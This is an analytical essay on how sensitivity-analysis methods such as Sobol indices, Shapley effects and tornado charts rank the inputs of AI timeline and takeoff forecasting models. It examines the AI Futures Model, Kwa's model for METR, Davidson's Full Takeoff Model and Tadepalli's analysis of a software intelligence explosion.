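δ_i = ½ E[ ∫ |f_Y(y) − f_Y|X_i(y)| dy ].

Here f_Y is the probability density of the output over all runs, and f_Y|X_i is its density among runs that share one value of X_i. The integral measures the area between the two curves, and the expectation averages it over the values X_i might take. The result lies between 0 and 1, and is 0 if learning the input would never change the forecast's distribution. It stays the same when the modeller replaces the time remaining with its logarithm. The modeller can also include "never" as an outcome with its own probability.

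Borgonovo's measure doesn't depend on how far the dates move. In the four-outcome example, learning either input rules out two of the four dates, so both inputs get a δ of 0.5, even though n changes the date by more months than d does. Unlike variance shares, the δ values for different inputs also don't divide up a total.

### Inputs that move together

The calculations so far rely on independent inputs, but many inputs in AI forecasts are plausibly correlated, such as Davidson's compute requirement and effective-compute gap. According to *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of research on flexible investments, the most widely used estimators of Sobol indices do not work on dependent data, though several authors have found ways to calculate the indices directly from stored inputs and outputs.

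When inputs are correlated, even perfectly calculated indices are hard to interpret, because learning one input also reveals something about the other. Suppose that in the four-outcome example d and n are both low or both high in three quarters of the runs. The first-order index of d rises from 0.27 to 0.61, and that of n from 0.69 to 0.84. They sum to 1.45, so they are no longer shares of a whole. The total index of d falls to 0.16, well below its first-order index, because knowing n already reveals much about d.

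Both figures for d are correct. Learning d first would remove 61% of the variance, and learning it after n would remove 16%. Shapley effects give each input a single share of the variance by averaging its contribution over every order in which someone could learn the inputs. The method comes from Lloyd Shapley's rule for dividing a group's gains among its members, which the statistician Art Owen applied to variance in 2014. With two inputs there are two orders, so the effect of d is the average of 0.61 and 0.16, or 0.39. The effect of n is 0.61, and the two effects add up to 1.

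With 33 inputs there are about 9 × 10^36 possible orders, so the modeller has to sample some of them at random. Shapley effects also don't show whether an input matters alone or through interactions or correlations. They are suited to dividing a forecast's spread among its inputs, but someone choosing which input to measure first still needs the first-order index.

Borgonovo's measure is also valid when inputs are correlated. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) lists a paper in which Borgonovo and Stefano Tarantola used it, alongside variance-based measures, to analyze the stability of a chemical reactor with correlated inputs.

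Sometimes the modeller can avoid correlated inputs by choosing different ones. Kwa's model for METR has two exponents, α for labour and ζ for computing power. Kwa drew their sum, between 0.8 and 1, and labour's share of it, between 0.12 and 0.35, and then calculated α and ζ. The exponents are correlated, but the sum and the share are independent and so could have ordinary Sobol indices.

### A Sobol analysis of an intelligence explosion

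Nobody appears to have published a reputable Sobol analysis of a model that predicts the date of an AI milestone. Kwa's plots of the median date against each input come close, but he didn't convert the curves into shares of variance.

A variance-based analysis does exist for a different output. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, examined whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, calls this a software intelligence explosion. In his model it requires two conditions:

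r_E = g_ν / g_R > 1

r_C = k × s × g_h / ((1 − σ) × g_R) > 1

The efficiency condition compares g_ν, the growth in the amount of work AI can do with the same computing power, with g_R, the growth in research labour. If efficiency doesn't grow faster than research effort, each round of improvement adds less research capacity than the next round needs. The capability condition requires the share of research tasks that only humans can do to shrink quickly enough. Tadepalli estimates the speed of this decline from g_h, the growth of METR's time horizon, s, the part of that growth due to software, and k, which describes how rare long tasks are. The last input, σ, measures how easily research tasks can substitute for one another.

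He drew the six inputs independently 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, a figure he declines to treat as the probability of an explosion. He then used a pick-freeze design to estimate the first-order indices of a yes-or-no output. Growth rates in the table are yearly multiples:

| Input | Central value | Range | First-order index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth, g_ν | 2.5 | 1.5 to 7.5 | 0.45 |
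| Research labour growth, g_R | 2.4 | 1.9 to 3.2 | 0.11 |
| Rarity of long tasks, k | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | 0.02 |
| Substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Software share, s | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | 0.01 |
| Time-horizon growth, g_h | 6.9 | 4.8 to 10.6 | 0.00 |

Efficiency growth accounts for most of the forecast's uncertainty. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the values of all five other inputs would remove only 24% of the variance, which is why Tadepalli calls better measurement of efficiency the most valuable step towards knowing whether an explosion is plausible.

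His six first-order indices add up to 0.61, so the other 39% of the variance comes from interactions between inputs. He didn't publish total indices, but the one for efficiency growth is 1 minus the joint index for the other five inputs, or 1 − 0.24 = 0.76. Its first-order index is 0.45, so interactions between efficiency growth and other inputs account for 31% of the variance.

Much of that must come from research labour, because the efficiency condition depends only on the ratio of the two growth rates, so knowing both would settle whether it holds. The condition failed in 44% of the draws, making an explosion impossible, and about seven-eighths of the remaining 56% were explosions. These shares imply that learning both rates would remove at least about 75% of the variance, although their separate indices add up to only 56%. Research labour's index of 0.11 therefore understates the value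 of measuring it, provided someone measures efficiency too. Research labour may also be the easier of the two to measure, since companies know how many researchers they employ.

The result for time-horizon growth is striking because so many forecasts start from the time horizon. However, it applies only to whether progress eventually accelerates, not to when anything happens. The capability condition held in 85% of the draws, so faster or slower horizon growth seldom changed the answer. Tadepalli also gave this input a fairly narrow range, and a different range could change its rank. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (Hart and Gremaud, 2018) cites a study in which new input distributions reordered the indices.

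Tadepalli draws the inputs independently because, he argues, they come from unrelated data. This is doubtful for efficiency growth and the software share, because he calculates the software share from another estimate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms are improving faster than he thinks, both inputs should probably be higher. The link may not affect the ranking much, since the software share matters only through the capability condition, which usually holds anyway.

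## How far does the ranking depend on the modeller's ranges and units?

A sensitivity ranking depends on the modeller's beliefs about the inputs as well as on the equations. Suppose a forecaster using the invented model is confident that the milestone needs between 6 and 8 further doublings, instead of between 4 and 12. The equation, the base case and the other two ranges stay the same. The illustrative results are:

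| Input and range | Average slope | Width of range | Swing in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of doublings, n, from 4 to 12 | 4 months per doubling | 8 | 32 |
| Number of doublings, n, from 6 to 8 | 4 months per doubling | 2 | 8 |
| First doubling time, d, from 3 to 6 | 7 months per month | 3 | 21 |
| Growth factor, g, from 0.85 to 1.05 | 72.5 months per unit | 0.2 | 14.5 |

With the narrower range, n drops from first place to last, although each extra doubling still adds four months.

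The Sobol indices change in the same way. If every value within the ranges is equally likely, the first-order index of n falls from 0.44 to 0.13, while that of d rises from 0.20 to 0.46 and that of g from 0.25 to 0.37. The index of d rises because each index is a share of the total variance, which has shrunk. The modeller knows no more about d than before, and moving it across its range has a slightly smaller average effect, 18.4 months instead of 20.5.

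### Steep responses and wide ranges

A swing is the average slope of the output multiplied by the width of the input's range, so an input can rank high because the output responds steeply to it or because the modeller is very unsure of it. Width counts for even more in a Sobol analysis. If the model is nearly linear, the variance that an input contributes is about

V_i ≈ (∂Y/∂X_i)² × Var(X_i),

so a range twice as wide contributes four times as much variance.

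If the model's output changes steeply with an input whose range is already narrow, only a precise measurement of that input will help the forecaster. If the slope is gentle and the range is wide, a rough measurement may remove most of the input's influence.

One input to the AI Futures Model is the factor by which research would speed up if a company had unlimited coding labour but no extra computing power for experiments. Its 90% interval runs from 2.0 to 201. Thomas Kwa counted it among the inputs that could extend the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence beyond six and a half years, mostly because it is so uncertain.

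The interval spans about 6.6 doublings. If each doubling had the same effect on the forecast, an input known to within a single doubling would need more than six times the effect per doubling to produce an equal swing. Evidence that narrowed the interval to between 10 and 40 would also cut the swing by 70%. The input therefore ranks high mainly because its value is so uncertain, and a modest experiment might lower its rank considerably.

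A steep response can also result from a software fault. Epoch AI warns that its GATE model is unreliable for some input ranges because the best investment plan is hard for the program to find. Epoch AI suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether the results jump.

A range that is too narrow is harder to notice than one that is too wide, because it makes the input look unimportant. The chapter *Sensitivity Auditing* suggests that modellers understate uncertainty more often than they overstate it, since a forecast with a narrow range looks more useful.

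### Units and scales

Rankings based on slopes can change with the units. In the invented model, expressing g as a percentage reduces its slope at the base case from 84 to 0.84 and moves it from first place to last. *Which Parameters Are Important?* (2018), a paper on risk assessment, describes differing units as a limitation of methods based on derivatives. Rankings based on swings or elasticities do not depend on the units.

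A change of scale is more serious, because it can alter which values the modeller treats as likely. A doubling time of 3 to 6 months is the same range as 2 to 4 doublings a year, and neither scale is obviously more neutral. If every doubling time in the range is equally likely, the average is 4.5 months. If every yearly rate is equally likely, the average doubling time is 4.2 months, and only a third of the draws exceed 4.5 months.

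The scale matters more when the range is wider. If every value between 2 and 201 were equally likely, 91% of the draws would be above 20. If the draws were instead spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, where the step from 2 to 20 counts the same as the step from 20 to 200, half would be above 20. A tornado chart drawn from the two ends of the range would have the same swing on either scale, but the Monte Carlo median and the Sobol indices could differ greatly.

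Logarithmic scales generally suit inputs that could plausibly be ten times larger or smaller than the best guess. Davidson used them in the Full Takeoff Model. For most inputs, he put half the probability between the slow value and his best guess, and the other half between his best guess and the fast value.

The choice also affects Kwa's model for METR. Kwa gave the slowness of automation, 1/v, a range of 1.5 to 4.2. At the midpoint, 2.85, going from 50% to 73% automation requires a 17-fold gain in efficiency. If he had written the same range in terms of v, the midpoint would have required a 9-fold gain.

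### Splitting, merging and fixing inputs

A modeller can lower an input's rank by splitting it into parts. Suppose the invented model counts the doublings up to an intermediate milestone separately from those after it. Each part has a base value of 3.5, a range from 2 to 6 and a swing of 16 months. The total still has a base value of 7 and runs from 4 to 12. The doubling time, with a swing of 21 months, is now at the top of the chart, although the modeller's range for the total has not changed.

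Drawing the two parts independently also reduces the uncertainty in the total. If every value in each range is equally likely, the variance of the total is half what it was when the modeller drew n directly, because the parts are seldom both high or both low. With ten equal parts, the variance would be a tenth. Unless the modeller correlates the parts, a detailed model can therefore produce a narrower forecast than a simple one without containing more evidence.

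Forecasters divide the same quantities into inputs differently. The Full Takeoff Model has one input for how quickly software improvements get harder to find and another for the losses when many researchers work in parallel, and Davidson's analysis of takeoff speed ranks them separately. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* combines the two effects in a single input, r, one of only three in the model. The AI Futures Model uses about six inputs for research taste, which Kwa's model does not treat separately from coding. Comparing these models by counting bars on their sensitivity charts would therefore be misleading. A fairer comparison would use a joint Sobol index for all the inputs that describe one mechanism, since that index doesn't depend on how many inputs the modeller splits the mechanism into.

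Some inputs to Kwa's model are fixed, like the trends in Cotra's model, so his chart omits them. Research staff double every year until 2029 and then grow by 10% a year, while computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. Yet he thought that superhuman AI researchers would arrive before 2036 unless someone deliberately slowed AI or progress hit a wall, which he described as including slower growth of both staff and computing power around 2030. He also fixed the present growth of software efficiency at 5-fold a year, although he named the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of two key uncertainties.

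Davidson's model once had a similar omission. AI can often do better on a task by using more computing power while working on it, which partly makes up for a smaller training run. One of Davidson's reviewers objected in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that the model had this trade-off turned off even though its results were very sensitive to it. Including the trade-off made Davidson's best-guess date about five years earlier, and the limit on the trade-off became one of the seven inputs he listed as most important for takeoff speed.

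### Inputs that constrain each other

In the Full Takeoff Model, the compute requirement for fully capable AI limits how large the effective-compute gap can be. Davidson thought that 10^27 operations' worth of effective compute would not be enough for AI to do 20% of cognitive tasks. The gap must therefore be less than nine orders of magnitude if fully capable AI needs 10^36 operations, and less than four if it needs 10^31.

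Independent draws would sometimes exceed this limit. When a set of inputs implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development, Davidson kept the compute requirement and redrew the other inputs. This lowered the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude. He also specified correlations, including a medium one between the requirement and the gap, but suspected that his correlations were too strong and had made extreme results too common.

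An illustrative example shows what such a rule does to a ranking. Suppose the gap is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 8 orders of magnitude, and developers cross half an order a year. The compute requirement is equally likely to be 3, 6 or 9 orders above today's level, and the modeller redraws any gap that is larger than the requirement:

| Requirement above today's level | Possible gaps | Average gap | Average takeoff in years |
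|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 or 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 9 | 2, 4 or 8 | 4.7 | 9.3 |

The rule lowers the average gap from 4.7 to 3.2 orders of magnitude. Takeoff time is the gap divided by the speed, so the requirement doesn't appear in the formula. Under the rule it still has a first-order Sobol index of 0.33, because learning that the requirement is low rules out the larger gaps and so shortens the expected takeoff. Its total index is zero, because it adds no information once the gap is known.

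A tornado chart would show no bar for the requirement, because changing it while holding the gap fixed has no effect. The chart would also include an impossible case, a gap of 4 with a requirement of 3. Shapley effects would be 0.17 for the requirement and 0.83 for the gap. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) compares Shapley effects with Sobol indices.

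Whether the requirement matters therefore depends on whether the reader wants to know what would change takeoff or what would help predict it. Davidson's reviewer asked for both kinds of analysis. The first would measure the effect of each input, averaged over the values of the others. The second would measure the correlation between each input and the result across all the Monte Carlo runs, with the inputs free to vary together.

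### Do ranges from experts or data solve the problem?

A modeller has good grounds for saying that a range taken from experts or measurements isn't arbitrary when several measurements of the same quantity agree, but few inputs to AI forecasts are like that. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), only some of the model's values rest on data, and the rest are "intuitive guesses".

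Asking more people does not necessarily help, because the answers depend on the question. In a 2023 survey of AI academics cited by the AI Futures Project, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. When METR (2026) asked survey participants how much AI tools had changed their work, the median answer was 1.4 to 2 times for the value of the work and 3 times for its speed.

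METR expects the answers about speed to overstate the gain in value. A modeller who used them anyway would get a very different input for Kwa's model, because an uplift of 3 implies that AI has automated 67% of research tasks, well above Kwa's range of 25% to 50%.

Specialists also disagree about ranges. Kwa reports that his colleague David Rein would raise the lower limit of 1/v, one of the model's two most influential inputs, from 1.5 to 2.1, which would make its range 22% narrower.

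Precise figures can hide how weak the evidence is. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* includes a "slowdown factor", which measures how much more text a human judge needs than an ideal statistical judge to tell AI writing from human writing. Epoch AI used an internal poll to inform its estimate, which has a median of 53.1, a 15th percentile of 9.84 and an 85th percentile of 290. It also called this input perhaps the most subjective in the model.

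Measured ranges are better than guesses, but the ranking can still depend on which measurements the modeller uses. Paleari and Confalonieri (2016), in *Sensitivity analysis of a sensitivity analysis*, tested this with a model of rice growth. They generated many input distributions from published values, to imitate modellers consulting different sources, and calculated Sobol indices for each set. The two most important inputs swapped places in 22% of cases. Uncertainty about a distribution mattered most for inputs with non-linear effects or interactions, which are common in AI forecasting models.

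The modeller also has to decide what the data measure. Davidson combined evidence about AI training, animal brains and human intelligence to reach a best guess of four orders of magnitude for the effective-compute gap. His reviewer argued that several of these comparisons gave only lower bounds, and that Davidson should use the largest of them instead of averaging. If so, four orders is closer to a minimum than a best guess. New data can also fall outside most of a model's distribution, as a 2026 measurement did for one model.

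Modellers can test how much their ranges matter, often without running the model again. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, reweight each stored run according to how likely its inputs would be under a different distribution, then recalculate the Sobol' indices. They look for the change in the distributions that would alter an index most. They reject changes that increase the sampling error too much, and suggest an increase of 50% as the limit.

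In the invented model, a modeller could narrow n to between 6 and 8 by giving zero weight to runs with other values. But reweighting cannot widen a range, because there are no stored runs outside it. Hart and Gremaud therefore recommend starting with wide ranges and making values near the best guess more likely.

### Checking a published ranking

Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, use the term "sensitivity auditing" for an extended review of models that inform policy. A reader can do a small version of it for an AI forecast:

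1. Find the low and high values behind each bar, and where they came from. Without them, the order of the bars has little meaning.
2. Divide each swing by the width of its range, using percentages or doublings so that the units match. This separates steep responses from wide ranges.
3. Replace any range that seems wrong. If the response is roughly straight, a range half as wide gives a bar half as long.
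4. List the quantities that the model holds fixed or leaves out, and group the inputs that describe the same mechanism.
5. Check that each low or high value could occur together with the base values of the other inputs.
6. Ask whether the order survives a second plausible set of ranges. If two inputs swap places, treat them as tied.

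## Which inputs decide the predicted date of automated coding?

A forecast based on the time horizon needs four inputs: today's horizon, the horizon an AI would need to reach the milestone, the present doubling time and the growth factor. The two horizons determine how many doublings remain:

n = log₂(required horizon / today's horizon).

The doubling time and the growth factor then determine how long those doublings take. In the published models, the growth factor can move the date by decades, while a plausible error in today's horizon usually moves it by months.

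The AI Futures Model adds a step by using the horizon inputs to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would require, according to AI Futures Project. It then projects when a leading company will have that much. The horizon inputs therefore affect the date mainly through the compute requirement.

### Errors in today's horizon

If the growth factor is 1, an error in today's horizon shifts the forecast by a fixed number of doublings. If the true horizon is a tenth of the measured one, the milestone is log₂ 10 = 3.3 doublings further away. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) estimates that a tenfold error shifts the forecast by only about two years. At the seven-month doubling time from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 3.3 doublings take 23 months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and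 colleagues, 2026) estimates a doubling time of 3.6 months, which would shorten the delay to 12 months.

The known errors are less than tenfold. When METR (2026) added longer tasks to its test, the upper confidence limit for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the November 2026 pace.

This result holds only if the error is the same for old and new AI models. METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the time for the rest. If those estimates are too high, they inflate the newest models' horizons more than the older models', which makes the calculated doubling time too short.

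In an illustrative case, the horizon appears to have doubled every 3.6 months for three years, but the latest measurement is ten times too high and the first is correct. The horizon has then doubled 6.7 times instead of ten, so the true doubling time is 5.4 months. A milestone that seemed seven doublings and 25 months away is 10.3 doublings and 56 months away. If every measurement were ten times too high, the doubling time would still be 3.6 months and the milestone would be 37 months away.

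### When each doubling is shorter than the last

The number of doublings matters much less if the growth factor is below 1, because the total time then has a limit, which is 40 months when d = 4 and g = 0.9. This illustrative table gives the time in months for the invented model, starting from a horizon of 27 hours:

| Doublings | Horizon reached, in working years | g = 0.9 | g = 0.95 | g = 1 | g = 1.05 |
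|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.7 | 20.9 | 24.1 | 28 | 32.6 |
| 12 | 55 | 28.7 | 36.8 | 48 | 63.7 |
| 20 | 14,000 | 35.1 | 51.3 | 80 | 132 |
| 40 | 15 billion | 39.4 | 69.7 | 160 | 483 |

With g = 0.9, raising the required horizon from 55 years to 15 billion years delays the predicted date by less than 11 months, compared with more than nine years with g = 1. Two forecasters who both expect the acceleration implied by g = 0.9 could therefore disagree widely about the required horizon and still predict similar dates.

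The forecast then requires a precise value for the growth factor, g. With d still at 4, the limit is 27 months for g = 0.85, 80 months for g = 0.95 and 400 months for g = 0.99, and there is no limit at g = 1.

### The starting horizon in the AI 2027 model

With its inputs at their medians, the horizon model behind *AI 2027* predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. With a constant doubling time, it predicted September 2028. The choice of curve therefore moved the date by 20 months.

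Both dates assume that AI would speed up research along the way, and the difference between them is larger without that assumption. The model started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and Lifland's median requirement was ten years. Those figures give 37 months with the 10% step and 73 months without it.

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the model. Titotal found that the starting horizon hardly mattered on the accelerating curve, because the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months regardless of the starting or required horizon.

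An absurd starting value shows the problem clearly. If the best AI could only do tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds, the milestone would be 36 doublings further away than from 15 minutes. This would add more than 13 years with a constant doubling time, but eight months with the 10% step. When a reader ran the full simulation from 15 nanoseconds, the most common arrival date was still in mid-2026. The median moved to 2035, presumably because more than half the runs did not use the accelerating curve.

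AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts the arithmetic but objects to changing the starting horizon alone. It argues that doubling time depends on how capable AI already is, so if AI had a much shorter horizon today, its doubling time today should also be longer, and the whole curve should move to later dates.

In the invented model with g = 0.9, their correction triples the delay caused by a shorter horizon today. Cutting today's horizon to a tenth and changing nothing else adds 5.6 months to a forecast of 20.9 months. If the doubling time also lengthens as they propose, the same cut adds 16.8 months, which is how long the less capable AI would take to reach a horizon of 27 hours.

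The reply works for a world in which AI is less capable than it really is, such as the one in the nanosecond test, but it works less well for measurement error. If all of METR's horizons were ten times too high, the observed doubling time would still be four months, and a modeller would have no reason to lengthen it. So on an accelerating curve the forecast is insensitive to that kind of error, which is a strength only if the curve is right.

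The original model also used the same starting horizon and the same 10% step in every run with an accelerating curve. Its range of dates therefore reflected uncertainty about whether growth would accelerate, but not about how strongly.

### Evidence about the growth factor

METR's measurements do not determine the growth factor. titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to them, each with three adjustable inputs, and found a negligible difference in fit. By 2030, one curve gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. AI Futures Project agreed that many different curves fit the data and said it relied more on two conceptual arguments for acceleration.

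One argument is that, by definition, an AI that could do every task human experts can do, however long, at the required success rate would have an infinite time horizon. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts. Growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the horizon became infinite, in which case g would be about 1 for most of the doublings that matter to the forecast. Lifland thought such a sudden change was possible but unlikely. The argument also assumes that a highly capable AI would keep its success rate above 80% on tasks of any length. If the rate eventually fell below 80%, the horizon would be very long but finite.

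The other argument is that long tasks depend more on planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes, while very short ones depend more on specialised knowledge. Lifland expects planning skills to carry over from one long task to another, so increasing the length of task an AI can do from 1,000 years to 2,000 should take less progress than increasing it from one minute to two. titotal was sceptical, partly because AI developers have far more examples of short tasks than of long ones to train on.

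Neither argument gives a value for the growth factor. To get one, Lifland judged how hard different increases in the horizon would be before calculating the growth factor his answers implied. When he compared going from one hour to four hours with going from one week to four weeks, his answer implied a growth factor of about 0.93. A similar comparison of weeks with years implied about 0.7.

At 2,000 working hours a year, these values mean that he judged the increase in weeks to be about 68% as hard as the increase in hours, and the increase in years about 13% as hard as the increase in weeks. If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 57 months with a growth factor of 0.93 and after 13 months with a factor of 0.7. Lifland chose a median of 0.92 for the AI Futures Model because 0.7 fitted past data poorly and seemed too aggressive compared with other trends.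 He said he was highly uncertain about both the value and the shape of the curve.

### The ranking in the AI Futures Model

In the published sensitivity analysis of the AI Futures Model, the growth factor has the largest effect on the predicted date of the Automated Coder, followed by the present doubling time and the required horizon. In his note for METR, Thomas Kwa reports that the growth factor alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

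The later date seems to come from combining a growth factor of 1 with Lifland's other inputs. With Kokotajlo's inputs in December 2025, switching to exponential growth moved the predicted date of the Automated Coder only from 2029 to 2034. This is probably because Kokotajlo's forecast required fewer doublings. His median requirement was an 80% horizon of three years, while Lifland's was about 125 years, a difference of 5.4 doublings. The growth factor therefore had less time to take effect, as in the invented model.

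The AI Futures Model also projects slower growth in computing power and staff in later years. When a higher growth factor raises the compute requirement, a company has to obtain the extra effective compute during those slower years, which lengthens the delay.

A faster doubling time can cancel much of the effect. When Kokotajlo tried exponential growth with a doubling time of about four months, close to the recent pace, the predicted date moved from 2034 to 2030. He was unsure whether to keep his other inputs the same in that case, since a different trend might change what a given horizon means.

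Tests on the model's public website suggest why the growth factor ranks above the doubling time. Raising the growth factor to 0.99 delayed the predicted date of the Automated Coder to January 2040, and raising the doubling time to 9.5 months delayed it to December 2039. But a doubling time of 9.5 months would be a marked slowdown even from the seven-month average since 2019, whereas a growth factor near 1 only requires the trend to stay roughly exponential. Raising the required horizon to the highest value the website allowed delayed the date less than either change.

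Kwa doubts that the latest dates fit the evidence on uplift. The model's website gave a median coding uplift of 1.6 for the start of 2026, which by his formula means that AI had automated 37.5% of the work. He assumed that it had automated at most 20% a year earlier. Extending that rise along an S-shaped curve gives 95% automation at a horizon of about 14 years, well below Lifland's 125 years, and a date before about 2045.

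Lifland replied that there was very little evidence about present uplift or the trend it follows. His objection is strong, because Kwa drew a curve through two estimates, neither of them a direct measurement. Still, a calculation like Kwa's could use evidence from outside the horizon data to rule out some growth factors. By August 2026, AI Futures Project was calling the unclear required horizon and the dispute over acceleration "huge weaknesses" of the horizon method, and had added uplift and revenue as alternatives.

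### The revision of April 2026

Kokotajlo revised the lower-ranked inputs in April 2026. AI Futures Project reports that he cut the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and the required 80% horizon from three years to one. With these changes, his median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The geometric formula can give a rough idea of how much each change contributed. This illustrative table assumes an 80% horizon of one hour at the time and a growth factor of 0.92. The results are in months:

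| | Three-year requirement | One-year requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of 5.5 months | 44.6 | 41.2 |
| Doubling time of 4 months | 32.4 | 30.0 |

The shorter doubling time alone moves the predicted date 12.2 months earlier, and the lower requirement alone moves it 3.4 months earlier. Together they move it 14.6 months earlier, slightly less than the sum because they interact. Kokotajlo's actual median moved by about a year and a half, but he used the full model, and the revision also included new METR data and a few minor changes.

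Dividing the requirement by three removes only the last 1.6 doublings, which are also the shortest. With g = 1, the lower requirement alone would have saved 8.7 months. The doubling time, by contrast, scales the length of every doubling.

Lifland's revision supports this reading. He cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 to 4.5 months, and AI Futures Project mentions no change to his required horizon. His median date still moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, about as far as Kokotajlo's.

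The doubling time and the requirement changed for different reasons. Both forecasters shortened the doubling time after METR updated its test and newer AI models continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo lowered the requirement because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, so that change reflects his judgement about what the horizon means for real programming. The project listed no change to the growth factor, the highest-ranked input.

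### A model without the time horizon

Kwa left the time horizon out of his eight-input model because he thought it was too poorly defined to determine the growth factor. In METR's sensitivity chart, the inputs that delay his milestone, 99% automation of AI research, the most are β (how quickly software improvements get harder) and 1/v (how slowly automation proceeds).

The importance of 1/v follows from the S-shaped automation curve. To go from a share f₀ of automated tasks to 99%, effective compute has to grow by a factor of

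exp[(1/v) × (ln 99 − ln(f₀/(1 − f₀)))].

Kwa's inputs imply that effective compute was growing 13-fold a year in January 2026, from a 5-fold gain in software efficiency and a 2.6-fold gain in computing power. If that pace continued and AI had automated 37.5% of tasks at the start, the results would be:

| Slowness of automation, 1/v | Growth in effective compute needed | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
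| 1.5 | 2,100-fold | 3.0 |
| 2.85 | 2 million-fold | 5.7 |
| 4.2 | 2 billion-fold | 8.4 |

These figures are illustrative because the pace in Kwa's model changes over time, but they show that 1/v has much the same role as the required horizon in the other models. It determines how much further AI must progress, and its range covers a factor of about a million in effective compute. The starting share matters less. Raising it from 25% to 50%, with 1/v at 2.85, makes the predicted date about 1.2 years earlier.

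The exponent β determines whether the pace can continue. Dividing Kwa's equation for software progress by S gives the growth rate:

S′/S = R × S^(−β), where R = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ.

R is the research effort, which combines labour and computing power. As S rises, the same effort produces slower growth in S, so R has to keep growing to maintain the pace. If S grows 5-fold a year, R has to grow by a factor of 5^β a year, which is 1.6 for β = 0.3 and 5 for β = 1.

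With both exponents at their middle values, Kwa's assumed growth in staff and computing power before 2029 raises R by a factor of about 2.2 a year, not counting further automation. That maintains the pace of software progress if β is no more than about 0.5. At higher values, progress slows unless automation makes up the difference. Like the growth factor, β determines whether later progress is faster or slower than today's.

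Labour's share of the research exponents, α/(α + ζ), has little effect on the date, even though AI mainly adds labour. Kwa explains that labour and computing power both grow quickly, so it hardly matters which one gets more weight.

The figures support his claim. Again without further automation, raising labour's share from its lowest value, 0.12, to its highest, 0.35, lowers the yearly growth of R before 2029 only from 2.3-fold to 2.2-fold. Automation adds to labour by leaving people fewer tasks. If its share of tasks rises from 37.5% to 99% by mid-2032, this effect alone increases the labour available for each remaining task by an average of 1.9-fold a year. With staff also growing by 10% a year after 2029, labour per remaining task grows about 2.1-fold a year, close to the 2-fold growth Kwa assumes for computing power in 2030.

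Labour's share would matter more if only labour or only computing power kept growing. For example, if computing power stopped growing while labour per task still rose 2.1-fold a year, R would grow by 8% a year at the lowest labour share and 26% at the highest. Kwa's chart cannot show this because he fixed both growth paths.

Kwa's model also has no counterpart to a growth factor below 1. To keep the forecast conservative, he assumed that automation follows the S-shaped curve without further acceleration. He expected rough estimates of uplift to give much narrower ranges than the time horizon does. Lifland was sceptical and thought the model gave an implausibly high probability of reaching 99% automation before 2040. Kwa replied that his overall view was more uncertain than the model's results.

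## Which inputs decide the speed of takeoff?

The speed of takeoff depends mainly on how quickly research gets harder, how much AI improves research, and whether experiments run short of computing power. The growth factor matters less here, though it has the largest effect on the predicted date of automated coding.

### The gap and the speed of crossing it

The Full Takeoff Model of 2023 is now mostly of historical interest, though later models borrowed parts of it. Takeoff time in this model is roughly the effective-compute gap divided by the average speed of crossing it. From his one-at-a-time test, Davidson ranked the seven inputs that changed takeoff speed most:

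| Rank | Input | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compute requirement | Effective compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks |
| 2 | Effective-compute gap | How much less compute is enough for 20% of the tasks |
| 3 | Parallel research penalty | How much research speeds up when effort doubles |
| 4 | Returns to software research | How much software improves for a given research effort |
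| 5 | Ease of automating AI research | How much easier it is to automate than the rest of the economy |
| 6 | Bottlenecks | How much the tasks AI cannot yet do hold back research |
| 7 | Thinking-time trade-off | How far extra computing power at run time can replace training |

The compute requirement comes first because it affects how fast developers cross the gap. Davidson estimated that in 2023 developers could still raise the largest training run's share of the world's AI chips 1,000- to 10,000-fold, but that by 2030 only a 10- to 100-fold increase would remain. If fully capable AI needs little compute, takeoff starts while developers can still raise that share a lot, so they cross the gap faster.

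The compute requirement has a much larger effect on the date of full automation than on the length of takeoff. Davidson repeated his Monte Carlo simulation with a median requirement of about 10^31 operations instead of 10^36. The median date moved from 2043 to 2034, but the median takeoff shortened only from 2.9 years to 1.7. The 10th percentile of takeoff length fell from 0.8 years to 0.5, and the 90th from 12.5 to 6.1. These takeoff times exclude runs that did not reach full automation by 2100.

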